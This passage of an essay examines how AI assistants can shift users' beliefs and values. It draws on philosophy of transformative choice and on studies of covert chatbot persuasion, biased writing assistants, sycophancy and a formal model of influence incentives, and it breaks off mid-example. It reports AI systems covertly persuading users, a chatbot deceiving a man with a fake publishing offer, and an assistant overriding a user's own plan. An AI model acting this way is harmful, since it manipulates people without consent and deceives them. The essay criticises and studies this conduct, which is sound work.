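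A smaller test within the same project helps to separate these factors. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed either to be positive about it or to give a balanced view. The positive version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight-week campaign. Three weeks later, the effect was still 0.101. The slant came from the chatbot's instructions in both this test and the covert campaign, but the topics were different, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that a slanted chatbot can persuade people quite well once they are discussing the relevant subject.

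The results also suggest that a slow influence can be hard to notice. People in the covert group were slightly more likely than others to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, by 0.13 standard deviations, compared with 1.55 after the open conversation. Someone who watched only the weekly opinion surveys would have found nothing. Comparing the chatbot's answers with an ordinary chatbot's would have been an easier way to detect the influence, and Velez and colleagues recommend independent audits of this kind.

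### Limits on steps, totals and destinations

We can compare the different kinds of limit using three people who all start at 40. Ruth jumps 30 points after a hidden push, Omar moves 3 points in each of ten open exchanges, and a third person drifts up 0.1 points a day for a year.

| Rule | Ruth | Omar | Slow drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5 points a step | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed, up to 76.5 |
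| At most 10 points of movement a year | Forbidden | Stopped after three exchanges | Stopped on day 100, free to resume next year |
| Never above 50 | Forbidden | Stopped after three exchanges | Stopped on day 100 for good |
| No hidden attempts to persuade | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden if hidden |

A limit on each step gives people time to react, but it doesn't stop small steps from adding up. A yearly cap of 10 points on total movement slows this drift but still allows 50 points in five years. A fixed line at 50 stops any drift past that point. Unlike a yearly cap, though, it doesn't limit movement back and forth, so a system could push someone up and down below 50 any number of times.

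The first three rules share a more serious fault in that they account for how far someone moved but not why. If Omar learned that his objection to the proposal rested on a false statistic, he should be free to move 30 points in an afternoon. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, a strict limit on speed would have blocked the open conversation and allowed the covert campaign. Numerical limits on opinion change therefore seem more suitable as a signal to pause than as a ban. When Omar reached 50, for instance, the assistant could show him how his view had changed since 40 and ask whether he wanted to continue.

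A pause of that kind would not have saved Gandhi, because he would have looked at the record and still asked for the next pill. When a change affects the values someone would use to judge it, the limit has to be set by an earlier decision or by another person, rather than by their present preferences. Such a limit can also block an improvement. Gandhi's oath protects a good man from becoming a bad one, but a bigot could swear just as firmly never to become more than 5% more tolerant.

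## Choices that change the person who chooses

Gandhi's oath and the bigot's both rely on values that the change would replace, and anyone who compares the person before with the person after must also choose which of the two sets of values to judge by. Suppose Maya is deciding whether to emigrate. She rates staying at home at 8 and emigrating at 5, but she knows that people who move abroad tend to take on some of the values around them. She expects that after a few years she would rate her life abroad at 9 and the life she gave up at 4. Emigrating is therefore a loss of 3 points by her present values and a gain of 5 by the values she expects to have later.

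Most choices don't raise this problem. Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021) gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk, which depends on how likely rain is and how much you mind getting wet. The walk is unlikely to change how much you mind getting wet, whereas emigrating may well change how much Maya minds being far from home.

### Paul on what nobody can know beforehand

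L. A. Paul's best-known example is an offer from Dracula. In Paul (2019), *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, you have one chance to become a vampire. Dracula's followers recommend it, and so does a friend who was unsure at first because drinking blood seemed disgusting. The friend is certain you will be happy, but says you must become a vampire to understand why.

Becoming a vampire would be *epistemically transformative* because it would teach you what being a vampire is like, which you can learn only by becoming one. It would also be *personally transformative* because it would change what you care about. Your friend's enthusiasm may show that vampires live well, or only that the bite changes people's desires.

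Either kind of transformation can happen without the other. People who try Vegemite for the first time learn a new flavour, but hardly any of them change their priorities. Someone from a police family may know exactly what the job is like before joining and still come to value obedience more after a few years as an officer.

Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, applies the first problem to parenthood. The argument runs roughly as follows:

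1. People are supposed to decide whether to have a child by thinking about what it would be like for them.
2. Choosing on that basis is rational only if they can put at least a rough value on each outcome.
3. The value depends on what the experience is like for them, and nobody can know what having a first child is like without having one.
4. A childless person therefore cannot rationally put even a rough value on becoming a parent.
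5. So it isn't rational to choose on that basis, whether the choice is to have a child or to remain childless.

Premise 3 draws on Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has learned everything about colour inside a black-and-white room and still learns something when she first sees red. The argument also applies to cautious rules for choosing under ignorance, because you can't pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad without knowing how bad each worst outcome would be.

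Paul isn't arguing that people shouldn't have children. Those who wanted an heir, or more help on the farm, had reasons that didn't depend on what parenthood would be like. The argument also doesn't require anyone's preferences to change, though Paul raises that possibility in a note. A person's present preferences might count against having a child, and the child's arrival might then change them so that parenthood turns out well. Someone who somehow knew what parenthood was like would still face this second problem, as Maya does.

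### Choosing in order to find out

Elizabeth Harman rejects premise 3, arguing that caring for a much younger sibling, or watching a close friend become a parent, gives at least some evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul replied that a person with enough experience of this kind may know what parenthood is like, in which case it isn't transformative for them. This reply preserves the argument but leaves unclear how many prospective parents the argument applies to.

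Others reject the step to premise 4. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) argue that partial knowledge is often enough to estimate how good an experience would be. They imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience, though nobody can describe it. Looking seems rational, and a prospective parent could similarly rely on surveys of other parents.

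Paul answers that deciding by surveys of parents replaces the usual way of choosing rather than showing that it can work. The surveys available in 2015 were mixed, and many found parents no more satisfied than childless people, or less so. If Sally followed them, she would have to stay childless because of an average, even though she has always thought a child would make her happy, which seems bizarre. Averages can also mislead. In an example from Sarah Moss, half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, but only one in ten of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who doesn't yet know whether they will have an epidural can't rely on the overall average.

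The mystery box is still a good answer to the problem of ignorance, but only because looking inside doesn't change people's tastes. If the box made everyone who looked love whatever it contained, their reports would be no more useful than the vampires'.

Paul proposes choosing for the sake of *revelation*. You decide by asking whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you would become, which is a preference you already have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics consider this a poor reason to have a child because it leaves out the child. It also doesn't help someone choose between two transformations, since you could be as curious about becoming a vampire as about becoming a parent.

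Discovery is also hard to reverse. According to *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021), people can drop out of college or leave a job or a family, but the experience will still have affected them. Maya could fly home after five years and recover her old options, but she couldn't go back to being the person she was before she left. Anyone checking whether a change is reversible therefore has to specify whether they mean recovering old options or returning to one's former self.

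### Letting every self count

Richard Pettigrew spent years trying to decide whether to adopt a child, and came to think that neither the present values nor the later ones should settle such a choice alone. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves. The present self decides for all of them, rather as a chief executive decides for a company, and should use a weighted average of their values:

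$$U(o) = \sum_{i} \alpha_i\, u_i(o)$$

Here $u_i(o)$ is how highly the self at time $i$ rates outcome $o$, and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. If the person isn't sure how their values will develop, they average over the possibilities according to how likely each is.

Leave Maya's past selves aside, and let $w$ be the weight she gives her later self. If she stays, her values don't change, so staying scores 8 whatever the weights are. Emigrating scores

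$$5(1-w) + 9w = 5 + 4w$$

which is more than 8 only if $w$ is more than 0.75. With equal weights, emigrating scores 7 and she should stay.

The calculation leaves out the 4 that Maya's later self would give to staying. That self exists only if she emigrates, so it would be judging a life at home that it isn't part of. Being glad afterwards is therefore a poor test of a choice. Pettigrew shows this with two pills. One makes you love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more, and it comes with a sorbet. The other makes you hate both, chocolate slightly less, and it comes with chocolate ice cream. The first pill is plainly the better choice, because you get a dessert you love instead of one you hate. Yet after the first pill you would wish you had the ice cream instead, and after the second you would be glad you didn't have the sorbet.

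The calculation assumes that a 9 from the later Maya means as much as a 9 from the present one. If living abroad only made her score more generously, so that her later 9 was worth 7 on her present scale, emigrating would score at most 7 and no weighting would favour it. Pettigrew proposes ways of matching the two scales. Paul doubts that such comparisons are possible, and objects that the whole method treats a person's future self as somebody else.

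The answer can also depend on how finely someone describes the outcomes. In one of Pettigrew's examples, adopting a girl scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If the outcomes are further divided by whether she is an introvert or an extrovert, adopting scores 0. Pettigrew replies that one level of description is the right one, but people facing a real decision may find it hard to tell which.

### Who sets the weights

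On Pettigrew's account, the present self has a good deal of freedom in setting the weights, but it should normally give some weight to every self. It may owe more to a past self whose sacrifices it benefits from, such as a self that spent years practising an instrument before losing interest in music. It may also favour the selves it feels closest to.

The main exception is that the present self may ignore selves whose values it finds morally abhorrent. Gandhi can therefore disregard the murderer he would become. But a bigot who finds tolerance abhorrent could disregard his tolerant later self on the same grounds. To allow the first and forbid the second, someone has to judge the result by deciding which values really are abhorrent.

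The weights matter even more if someone else can choose which later self comes about. Suppose Maya gives her later self a quarter of the weight, and an AI assistant wants her to emigrate. The assistant needs a later Maya whose rating $x$ satisfies

$$0.75 \times 5 + 0.25x > 8$$

or $x > 17$. On a scale that stops at 10 this is impossible. On an open scale, the assistant only has to make her enthusiastic enough. It could also work on the weights, by making the later self seem familiar, or lead her through a series of selves that each resemble the one before so closely that she gives it most of the weight.

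Pettigrew considers a similar case with a government in place of the AI. A *nudge* changes how people see their options without removing any, as when a cafeteria lists the healthy food first. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein held that a nudge is legitimate if the people nudged would judge themselves better off afterwards. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) replies that a nudge into parenthood could pass this test merely by changing what people value. A nudge passes the replacement test if the weighted average favours it both before and after the nudge.

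That test still permits a lot. In Pettigrew's example, a man rates remaining child-free at 12 and becoming a parent at 8, but as a parent he would rate parenthood at 128. With a quarter of the weight on the later self, parenthood scores 38, so the government may nudge him towards a life he currently doesn't want. The later rating is so high that parenthood would score above remaining child-free with any weight over one thirtieth.

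Many people haven't set any weights, and Pettigrew thinks a government may nudge these people only if it has strong evidence of what weights they would have set. The reason is that nobody with so much power over people's lives should be shaping what they want. Nudging doesn't violate their autonomy if autonomy means endorsing one's own goals on reflection, because the new parent does endorse them. The objection to nudging is about the process, and it applies equally to a company whose assistant talks to millions of people every day.

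### Changing one's own values on purpose

Averaging treats the later self as already formed, so that someone only has to predict its ratings. Agnes Callard's theory of *aspiration* is about how a person becomes that later self. Someone who wants to appreciate wine can't yet taste what experts taste, and has only an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp" of why it is worth the effort. They act on *proleptic reasons*, provisional reasons that stand in for the better ones they hope to acquire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Callard sees parenthood this way too, because many people think and learn about it for a long time before they have a child.

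This avoids the main weakness of choosing for discovery, because an aspirant cares about wine in particular, not just any new experience. An observer can also check whether the aspirant's grasp of the value improves with practice. If it does, that is a reason to go on, but something has gone wrong if the aspirant only gets better at repeating what the experts say.

But proleptic reasons aim at something good, so the account assumes that the goal is good. A recruit to a violent gang can start from a vague sense of what the older members admire and work as patiently as the wine lover to acquire their values, so the effort itself doesn't distinguish the two.

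In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster distinguished two ways people come to want what they can have. An *adaptive* preference shifts to fit what is available without the person intending it, as when a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. In *character planning*, people deliberately shape their own desires. In an example from Pettigrew, Giang values seriousness but would like to value it slightly less, so he considers spending more time with a friend who strikes a better balance. He is acting on a *meta-preference*, a preference about how his own preferences should change.

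A fox that trained itself to stop wanting grapes could end up exactly like one that fooled itself, so we can't tell them apart by comparing end states. Elster noticed that adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the options change. If the grapes come within reach, the fox that fooled itself may find them sweet again, whereas a preference based on learning should survive. Being easy to reverse usually counts in favour of a change, but here it suggests that the fox never had a good reason for its opinion.

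When Alice asked her assistant to refuse her requests for unhealthy food, she was planning her own character, and the assistant overrode her plan. But changing yourself deliberately doesn't guarantee a good result. A man serving an unjust life sentence might train himself to want nothing outside the prison. That may be wise, and he achieved his contentment himself, but it isn't a reason to keep him in prison.

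### Opting, converting and drifting

People often change a great deal without planning to. Ullmann-Margalit (2006), in *Big Decisions*, compares the theory of rational choice to Newton's physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. Small decisions include choosing between identical cans of soup, where nothing favours one over the other. Large decisions transform the person and can't be revoked.

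Ullmann-Margalit distinguished three ways people enter a new life. In *opting*, a person knows that the decision is transformative and irrevocable, and they keep thinking about the life they turned down. In *converting*, a new outlook overtakes them, as in the biblical story of Saul on the road to Damascus. In *drifting*, they take small steps and see only afterwards that their life has changed direction.

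Ullmann-Margalit's practical advice was to be reasonable where one can't be rational, by making a big decision less abrupt and easier to back out of. A couple might live together before they marry. This is good advice, but it blurs the distinction between deciding and drifting, because people also drift through small steps that each have an exit. A couple who never discuss marriage may find after ten years that they have in effect decided. When change is gradual, somebody needs to ask at some point where it is heading, as the example of the self-torturer's dial also showed.

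*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) applies these categories to AI. A security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems in his spare time talked for months to a chatbot, which praised the poems and then offered him a publishing contract with a 100,000 yuan advance. It named a place to meet an agent, but nobody came. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took them by train to the company's office. Ji's second case is a student who chooses computer science because AI makes it look valuable, while AI is also changing the jobs the degree leads to. Ji argues that in both cases people seem to be opting, but a system has already shaped which futures look attainable.

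The guard's case is alarming, but an ordinary rule against deception would cover it. The student's case is closer to drifting, and it is harder to identify anything the AI did that a university prospectus doesn't do. Ji's first remedy, that systems should admit the limits of their predictions, would be useful in either case. It wouldn't guarantee a good life, since Ji points out that people may find satisfaction in a life they drifted into and pain in one they opted for.

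### The nobleman and his wife

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he fears his ideals will fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document.

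Normally the person who received a promise can release the one who made it. Parfit argued that being the same person is not enough to do this. As Pettigrew explains the view, the self who wants to cancel the promise must also have strong psychological connections, such as shared memories and beliefs, to the self who received it. If too few remain, the wife may reasonably think that the only man who could release her no longer exists.

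How the husband lost his ideals should also matter to his wife. If he lost them because he grew comfortable, she has good reason to refuse, because he foresaw that. If he has discovered that the transfer would leave the peasants in debt to a worse landlord, his younger self would probably have wanted to know. But how he changed can't settle everything, because whether the peasants need the land doesn't depend on whether his younger or older self counts as her husband.

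An assistant that holds a user's earlier instructions, as Alice's did, is in much the same position as the wife, except that it may also talk to the user every day and so help cause the change of mind that would release it from those instructions. In that case, even a sincere request to cancel them is weak evidence that the assistant should comply.

### What two selves can agree on

The young nobleman and the middle-aged one disagree about the land, but they might agree that slipping a drug into his tea would be an unacceptable way to change his mind. Maya's present and later selves might both object to an assistant that hid the drawbacks of emigrating. People who can't agree on the result can sometimes agree on which routes to it are unacceptable, and this is probably the best reason for judging the process when values change. Such agreement isn't guaranteed, because a Gandhi who has become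 murderous may not mind how it happened.

Ruling out bad routes also leaves a lot undecided. Maya may have honest information, plenty of time and a return ticket, and still not know whether to go. Other people can check that nobody is deceiving or rushing her, but they can't tell her how much weight her later self deserves.

Judging the process helps least when the person has few values to begin with. Parents of a deaf child may have to decide about a cochlear implant before the child is three. The child can't consent and has left no earlier instructions to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that growing up in a hearing community or a deaf one may produce two people so different that neither could put a value on the other's life. The parents can take their time and talk to deaf and hearing adults, but they still have to decide what would be good for their child.

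## Consent and legitimate influence

Most people who use AI systems are adults, so a system could ask for their consent before trying to change their minds, whereas a two-year-old can't consent to a cochlear implant. In medical ethics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, consent is valid when a person who is capable of making the decision understands what it involves and agrees voluntarily. Without valid consent, a substantial intervention on a capable adult is normally impermissible, even if doctors recommend it and it would benefit the patient.

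For a change in what someone believes or values, this comes to three conditions:

- *Information*: the person knows who is trying to influence them, by what means and to what end.
- *Freedom to refuse*: the person has a reasonable alternative. Tufts University's *Consent and Consent Theater* notes that consent is probably invalid if the only choice is to take it or leave it, or if it comes bundled with other consents. Someone who accepts an assistant's terms of use because their job requires it hasn't agreed to the political persuasion mentioned on page 40.
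- *Power to stop*: the person can withdraw at any time. Participants have this right in nearly all research on human subjects, as Data & Society's *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* points out.

A patient who has agreed to an operation several times can still change their mind, and the doctors must then not operate. A valid refusal also requires less understanding than valid consent. Suppose a patient turns down a safe operation because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact, and there is no time to correct him. His refusal is uninformed, yet current medical practice forbids strapping him to the bed and operating. By the same reasoning, an assistant should stop trying to persuade someone who objects, even if the objection rests on a mistake, but it can't treat every yes as permission.

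### When a warning doesn't help

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026) reports two experiments that tested whether an honest warning gives people all the information they need. In the experiments, 2,582 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty while an AI assistant suggested ways to finish their sentences that favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, the writers' attitudes had moved towards the AI's position, and the effect was stronger than when people saw the suggestions as fixed text. Most of the writers did not notice the bias or its influence. According to The Transmitter, most called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

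Warnings before or after the task made no difference. Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped".

People can consent to something they can't resist, as patients do when they accept an anaesthetic. So although the warnings failed to protect people from the assistant's influence, this doesn't prove that nobody could validly consent to a biased assistant. But consent covers an action only under a particular description, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, and the people who were warned had at most agreed to write with a biased tool, not to think differently about the death penalty. A label that reads "this assistant may be biased" doesn't give the designer permission to influence people's views.

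*Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on the ethics of social robots, argues that however much users know, they haven't consented if the decision was never truly theirs, and that hidden influence can keep it from being theirs. This is convincing when the influence bears on the consent itself, for example if a robot charms its owner into sharing recordings from their home. As a general rule, though, it would leave hardly any agreement valid, because advertising and upbringing shape people's decisions in ways they rarely notice.

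### Before, during and after

If a system asks for consent before it starts, its influence can't yet have affected the answer. The answer may be badly informed, though, because people can't always know what a new outlook will be like. They can often agree to a process instead. Omar can't tell where ten conversations will leave him, but he can know that the assistant will show its sources, that no hidden sponsor is paying for its replies and that he may stop whenever he likes. His agreement to those terms is better informed than any agreement to end up at 70 could be.

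People asked partway through a change have some experience of it and can still turn back. But their answers partly reflect the influence so far, as Gandhi's did after the fifth pill, and they can't object to something they haven't noticed. In the Hong Kong experiment on moral judgments, people rated the persuasive chatbot about as likable and convincing as the neutral one. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* concludes that they were unaware of the attempt to influence them. The ratings are only indirect evidence of this, since people can notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still like it. Asking them outright, as Velez and colleagues did in their eight-week study, would have been better.

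After a change, people know the result, but the influence that changed them may also have produced their approval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that algorithms will one day predict which patients would be glad to have had a treatment they are refusing. Doctors who require consent can't give the treatment on the basis of such a prediction. The prediction would be an even weaker reason to intervene if it came from a system that changes people's values, because the system could make its own prediction come true.

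Asking people whether they approve of a change before, during and after it is better than asking once, because an early answer isn't shaped by the influence and a later one is better informed. But approval at all three points doesn't prove that the influence was legitimate. Someone might join a cult out of curiosity, enjoy every meeting and still feel grateful ten years later.

### Three people who come to love jazz

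Nora Ammann, who works on AI safety, argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023) that some changes in values are legitimate and others are not, and that designers should build AI systems that neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. Ammann judges a change only by how it came about, because judging the new values directly would run into Maya's problem.

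Ammann illustrates the test with three people who end up loving jazz:

| | Daniel | Elsa | Finley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Falls asleep at a concert, but suspects he is missing something | Joins a cult that venerates jazz | Has no particular view of jazz |
| Cause of the change | Weeks of attentive listening and more concerts | Coercive persuasion, including psychoactive drugs | Videos that a recommender system keeps showing |
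| Power to stop | Full | Badly weakened by the cult's methods | Some, though feeds can encourage compulsive viewing |
| Ammann's verdict | Largely legitimate | Largely illegitimate | Not clearly either |

Loving jazz is harmless, so comparing the start and end of the change can't explain why Elsa's case is troubling. Ammann explains it with two criteria: how far the person determined the process, and how far they could slow, halt or redirect it. Daniel, whose effort resembles what Callard calls aspiration, meets both. Elsa may have gone to the first meetings freely, but the cult then set about weakening her ability to choose. Finley didn't set out to appreciate jazz, and the company's commercial interests shaped what the recommender showed. But nobody coerced Finley, who could have closed the app.

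The criteria can be met to varying degrees, and Ammann presents them as a starting point that still needs testing against cases such as parenting and education. These cases are hard because children don't choose which manners or religion to learn and have little power to stop the lessons, so a strict reading of the criteria would make most upbringing illegitimate. One could reply that a good upbringing leaves children able to question it later. That defense is reasonable because children can't make the choice themselves, so it would be a poor excuse for secretly influencing adults.

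People may also have good reason to give up the power to stop. One of Ammann's readers compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping halfway is dangerous. A heavy drinker might ask a clinic to keep them for two weeks, even if they ask to leave on the third day. Ammann's first criterion supports this arrangement, but the second counts against it, as would the medical rule that a patient's latest refusal takes precedence. A short fixed term seems a sensible compromise, since it limits the damage if the commitment was a mistake.

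Ammann also accepts a much more serious drawback. Suppose someone could make everyone in the world peaceful by pressing a button. Ammann's account forbids pressing it unless it works through a process that each person could back out of. Many people would find this hard to accept, because not pressing the button would allow future wars, whose victims won't have consented to them either.

Ammann defends legitimacy on the grounds that giving it up risks much worse outcomes. This is a strong argument against a general permission to press such buttons, because the people who want to use them will often be wrong about the result or have worse aims than peace. It is weaker against this button, which works perfectly by assumption. Ammann would need to treat control over one's own values as a constraint in Nozick's sense, which holds even when the outcome is certain, to forbid this button too. A button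 that disabled every weapon would also act on people without asking them, but it would leave them free to go on wanting war. Anyone who would press the weapons button but hesitate over the original one probably thinks control over one's own values matters in itself.

### Asking people how they want to change

Asking for Finley's own view might make the case easier to settle. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that analysing what caused a change can't show whether it is welcome. A designer also has to know what people think of their own preferences. For example, one person may like a film but wish they didn't, while another dislikes mushrooms but would love to enjoy them. If a recommender taught both people to like more of what it offered, it would benefit the second.

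People also care about how their preferences change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call these attitudes *preference-change preferences*. Finley might be delighted to love jazz and still resent having acquired the taste from a feed designed to keep people watching. A system that evaluated only the result would miss that resentment.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender that could predict its effect on a user should describe that effect and ask permission first, somewhat like film classifications, which warn viewers what a film contains. It could also show people the preferences it has inferred. Someone who had watched a few musicals from the 1970s could then say whether they really like them or just happened to watch them.

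But a system can shape meta-preferences too. As Ashton and Franklin concede, a recommender could first change what a user wants to want, and then change the user's tastes with the user's full permission. Suppose Finley doesn't want a feed to form their tastes. For a month, the feed shows Finley cheerful videos about letting go and trusting the algorithm, then asks again. To object to the second answer, Finley would need a preference about how meta-preferences should change, and the feed could shape that preference too, along with any higher-level preference.

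Some philosophers and economists try to avoid this problem by appealing to *idealised preferences*, the ones a person would have with full information, time to reflect and no pressure. Franklin and colleagues reply that choosing these conditions already expresses a meta-preference. Some people think they are most themselves in the emotional parts of their lives, and they would choose different conditions.

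As with Gandhi's pills, a designer could stop the regress by relying on people's earlier answers or by having somebody else ask the questions. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, which would help, but they say nobody knows how easily a recommender could shift them. Designers also shouldn't always defer to earlier answers. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong first-order preference. For example, someone who vaguely wishes they liked opera may have good reasons for choosing football.

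### Measuring influence against public deliberation

Another approach is to find a process of changing minds that most people already accept, and check whether AI systems have similar effects. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses the *deliberative poll* as that process, which political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, then survey them again.

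The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, with 2,460 participants in total. The proposals concerned taxes and benefits, voting, energy and the behaviour of chatbots. They then recruited 4,088 other Americans and assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters discussed their topic with the model, for ten minutes on average. The rest talked to the model about travel.

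On average, opinion moved in the same direction as it had in the polls. The association was statistically significant for the proposals on American policy (p = 0.02) and for those on chatbots (p = 0.01), and the people who talked about travel showed no such pattern. These figures make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't measure how close the match was. The six models had similar influence, even though people found some of them considerably more accurate and enjoyable than others.

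Disagreement did not fall as it had in the polls:

| American policy proposals | Deliberative polls | Conversations with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the spread of opinion (standard deviation) | −0.13 | +0.11 |
| Change in the gap between Democrats and Republicans | −0.31 | +0.03 |

The party gap did not change detectably after the AI conversations. The increase in the spread of opinion was statistically significant relative to people's own earlier answers but not relative to the travel group (p = 0.07), so the conversations may not have caused it. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear more often than political opponents do, but they didn't test this. An equally simple explanation is that nobody in these conversations had to listen to a fellow citizen from the other party.

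Hewitt and colleagues call their benchmark procedural because its standard comes from a fair procedure. But it measures a change between two surveys, so Ruth's hidden push and Omar's open conversations could score equally well. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt warn that a model could move people in the "right" direction for the wrong reasons, for instance by using faulty arguments or presenting only one side. They therefore recommend using the benchmark alongside tests of accuracy and balance, and advise developers against training models to score well on it.

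The benchmark is most useful as a warning sign. If a model regularly shifted people's opinions in the opposite direction from a deliberative poll, somebody should find out why, especially if the new opinions suited the company that made the model. There might be an innocent explanation, such as the model giving people good information that the poll left out.

### Handing judgment to a chatbot

While *DeliberationBench* assigned people a topic to discuss with a chatbot, *Who's in Charge?* examined conversations whose topics people chose themselves. The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, using AI models to classify them so that nobody had to read users' chats. Among other things, they looked for conversations that could distort users' value judgments because the users were handing moral questions over to the AI. They rated a case as moderate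 if the user regularly relied on Claude to say what was right or wrong, and as severe if the user did so systematically, with remarks such as "I only trust your ethical guidance".

Anthropic, which makes Claude, puts the rate of severe cases at about 1 in 2,100 conversations, or roughly 700 in the sample. Moderate cases were about ten times as common. These are estimates of risk, because a person's own values are rarely clear from a transcript. The ratings are also approximate. The AI classifier was within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

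In most of the moderate and severe cases, Claude judged someone's character, often calling a partner or relative "toxic" or "manipulative". Users had nearly always asked for this judgment, with questions like "am I wrong?", and they rarely disputed it.

This poses a difficulty for Ammann's criteria. The users started these conversations, chose the questions and could have left, so they seem to have determined the process and kept the power to stop it. Yet Anthropic describes them as voluntarily giving up their judgment, and says Claude went along with this. Deferring to someone isn't always a mistake, and people have long taken such questions to priests and friends. But to rule out the worrying cases, self-determination has to include doing some of one's own thinking, as well as being free to begin and end the conversation.

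### How far to trust a thumbs-up

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Where the transcript contained signs that the harm had actually happened, ratings fell below average if users had apparently acted against their values or made judgments that weren't their own, but stayed above average if they had apparently adopted false beliefs.

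The study didn't follow anyone over time, so it doesn't show that people approved at first and regretted it later. The classifier often identified distorted actions and value judgments from users' own expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me", so poor ratings from these users are unsurprising. People who came to believe something false usually didn't know it, so they had no reason to regret it. The comparison also doesn't show that users preferred the risky replies, because they never saw a different reply to the same question.

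The ratings do show that approval doesn't reliably reveal this kind of problem. The Transmitter describes experiments on flattery that suggest one reason. People trusted sycophantic replies more and often called the models that gave them "objective" or "fair", even when the models only echoed their views. These users would probably say they had been well informed, so asking whether they consented wouldn't uncover the problem either.

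Developers often train assistants with a *preference model*, a program that predicts which of several replies people would like best. *Who's in Charge?* tested one on 360 prompts written to elicit replies that take over the user's judgment. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies did not much change how often the chosen reply did this. Training on approval may therefore not cause the problem, but there is little reason to expect it to fix it.

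If someone dislikes how an assistant is influencing them, that is a good reason to stop. Their approval should carry less weight, as in medical consent, and a thumbs-up is a poor reason to continue. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that assistants could check in with users from time to time. A check-in would be more informative if someone other than the assistant did it some days later and asked what the user now believes and why, as well as whether they are satisfied.

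## What an AI should aim for when it can change what people want

A developer who puts little trust in thumbs-up ratings still has to choose an aim for the assistant. "Give people what they want" is incomplete if the assistant can change what they want, because it doesn't specify whether to satisfy their wants from before or after the change. Carroll and colleagues built a formal model of this problem and used it to compare eight possible aims.

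### A model in which preferences can move

Reinforcement learning usually relies on a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each next state is, and a single reward function. The *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* of Carroll and colleagues adds the person's cognitive state, $\theta$. This includes everything that affects how the person rates things, so it covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences. An action can now change both the world and the person:

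$$(s_t, \theta_t) \xrightarrow{\;a_t\;} (s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1})$$

Each $\theta$ has its own reward function, $R_\theta$, which can score any step, including steps that happen while the person is in another state of mind. For example, someone sober may have firm views on what a bartender should serve them when they are drunk, and different views once they are drunk. If one policy is best under $R_\theta$ for every $\theta$ the person could reach, the system can follow it. If no policy is, Carroll and colleagues call the situation *normatively ambiguous*, and somebody has to choose which $\theta$'s scores count.

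They define influence by comparison with natural preference change, the way the person would have developed if the system had done nothing. An agent's policy $\pi$ influences the person if

$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

Here $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of always doing nothing, and $H$ is the *horizon*, the number of steps over which the system adds up reward. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every optimal policy under it influences the person.

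This definition is deliberately broad. It covers a patient tutor, a skilled liar, and a system that changes someone as a side effect, so an influence incentive is a reason to examine a system closely but does not prove that the system will do harm. The definition also has the same difficulties as other inaction baselines, such as deciding what "doing nothing" means for an assistant that people rely on every day.

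### When it starts to pay to change Bob

Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want more of them if he came to believe them, gives these scores:

| | Bob at the start | Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| The feed shows him conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |
| The feed does nothing | 10 | −100 |

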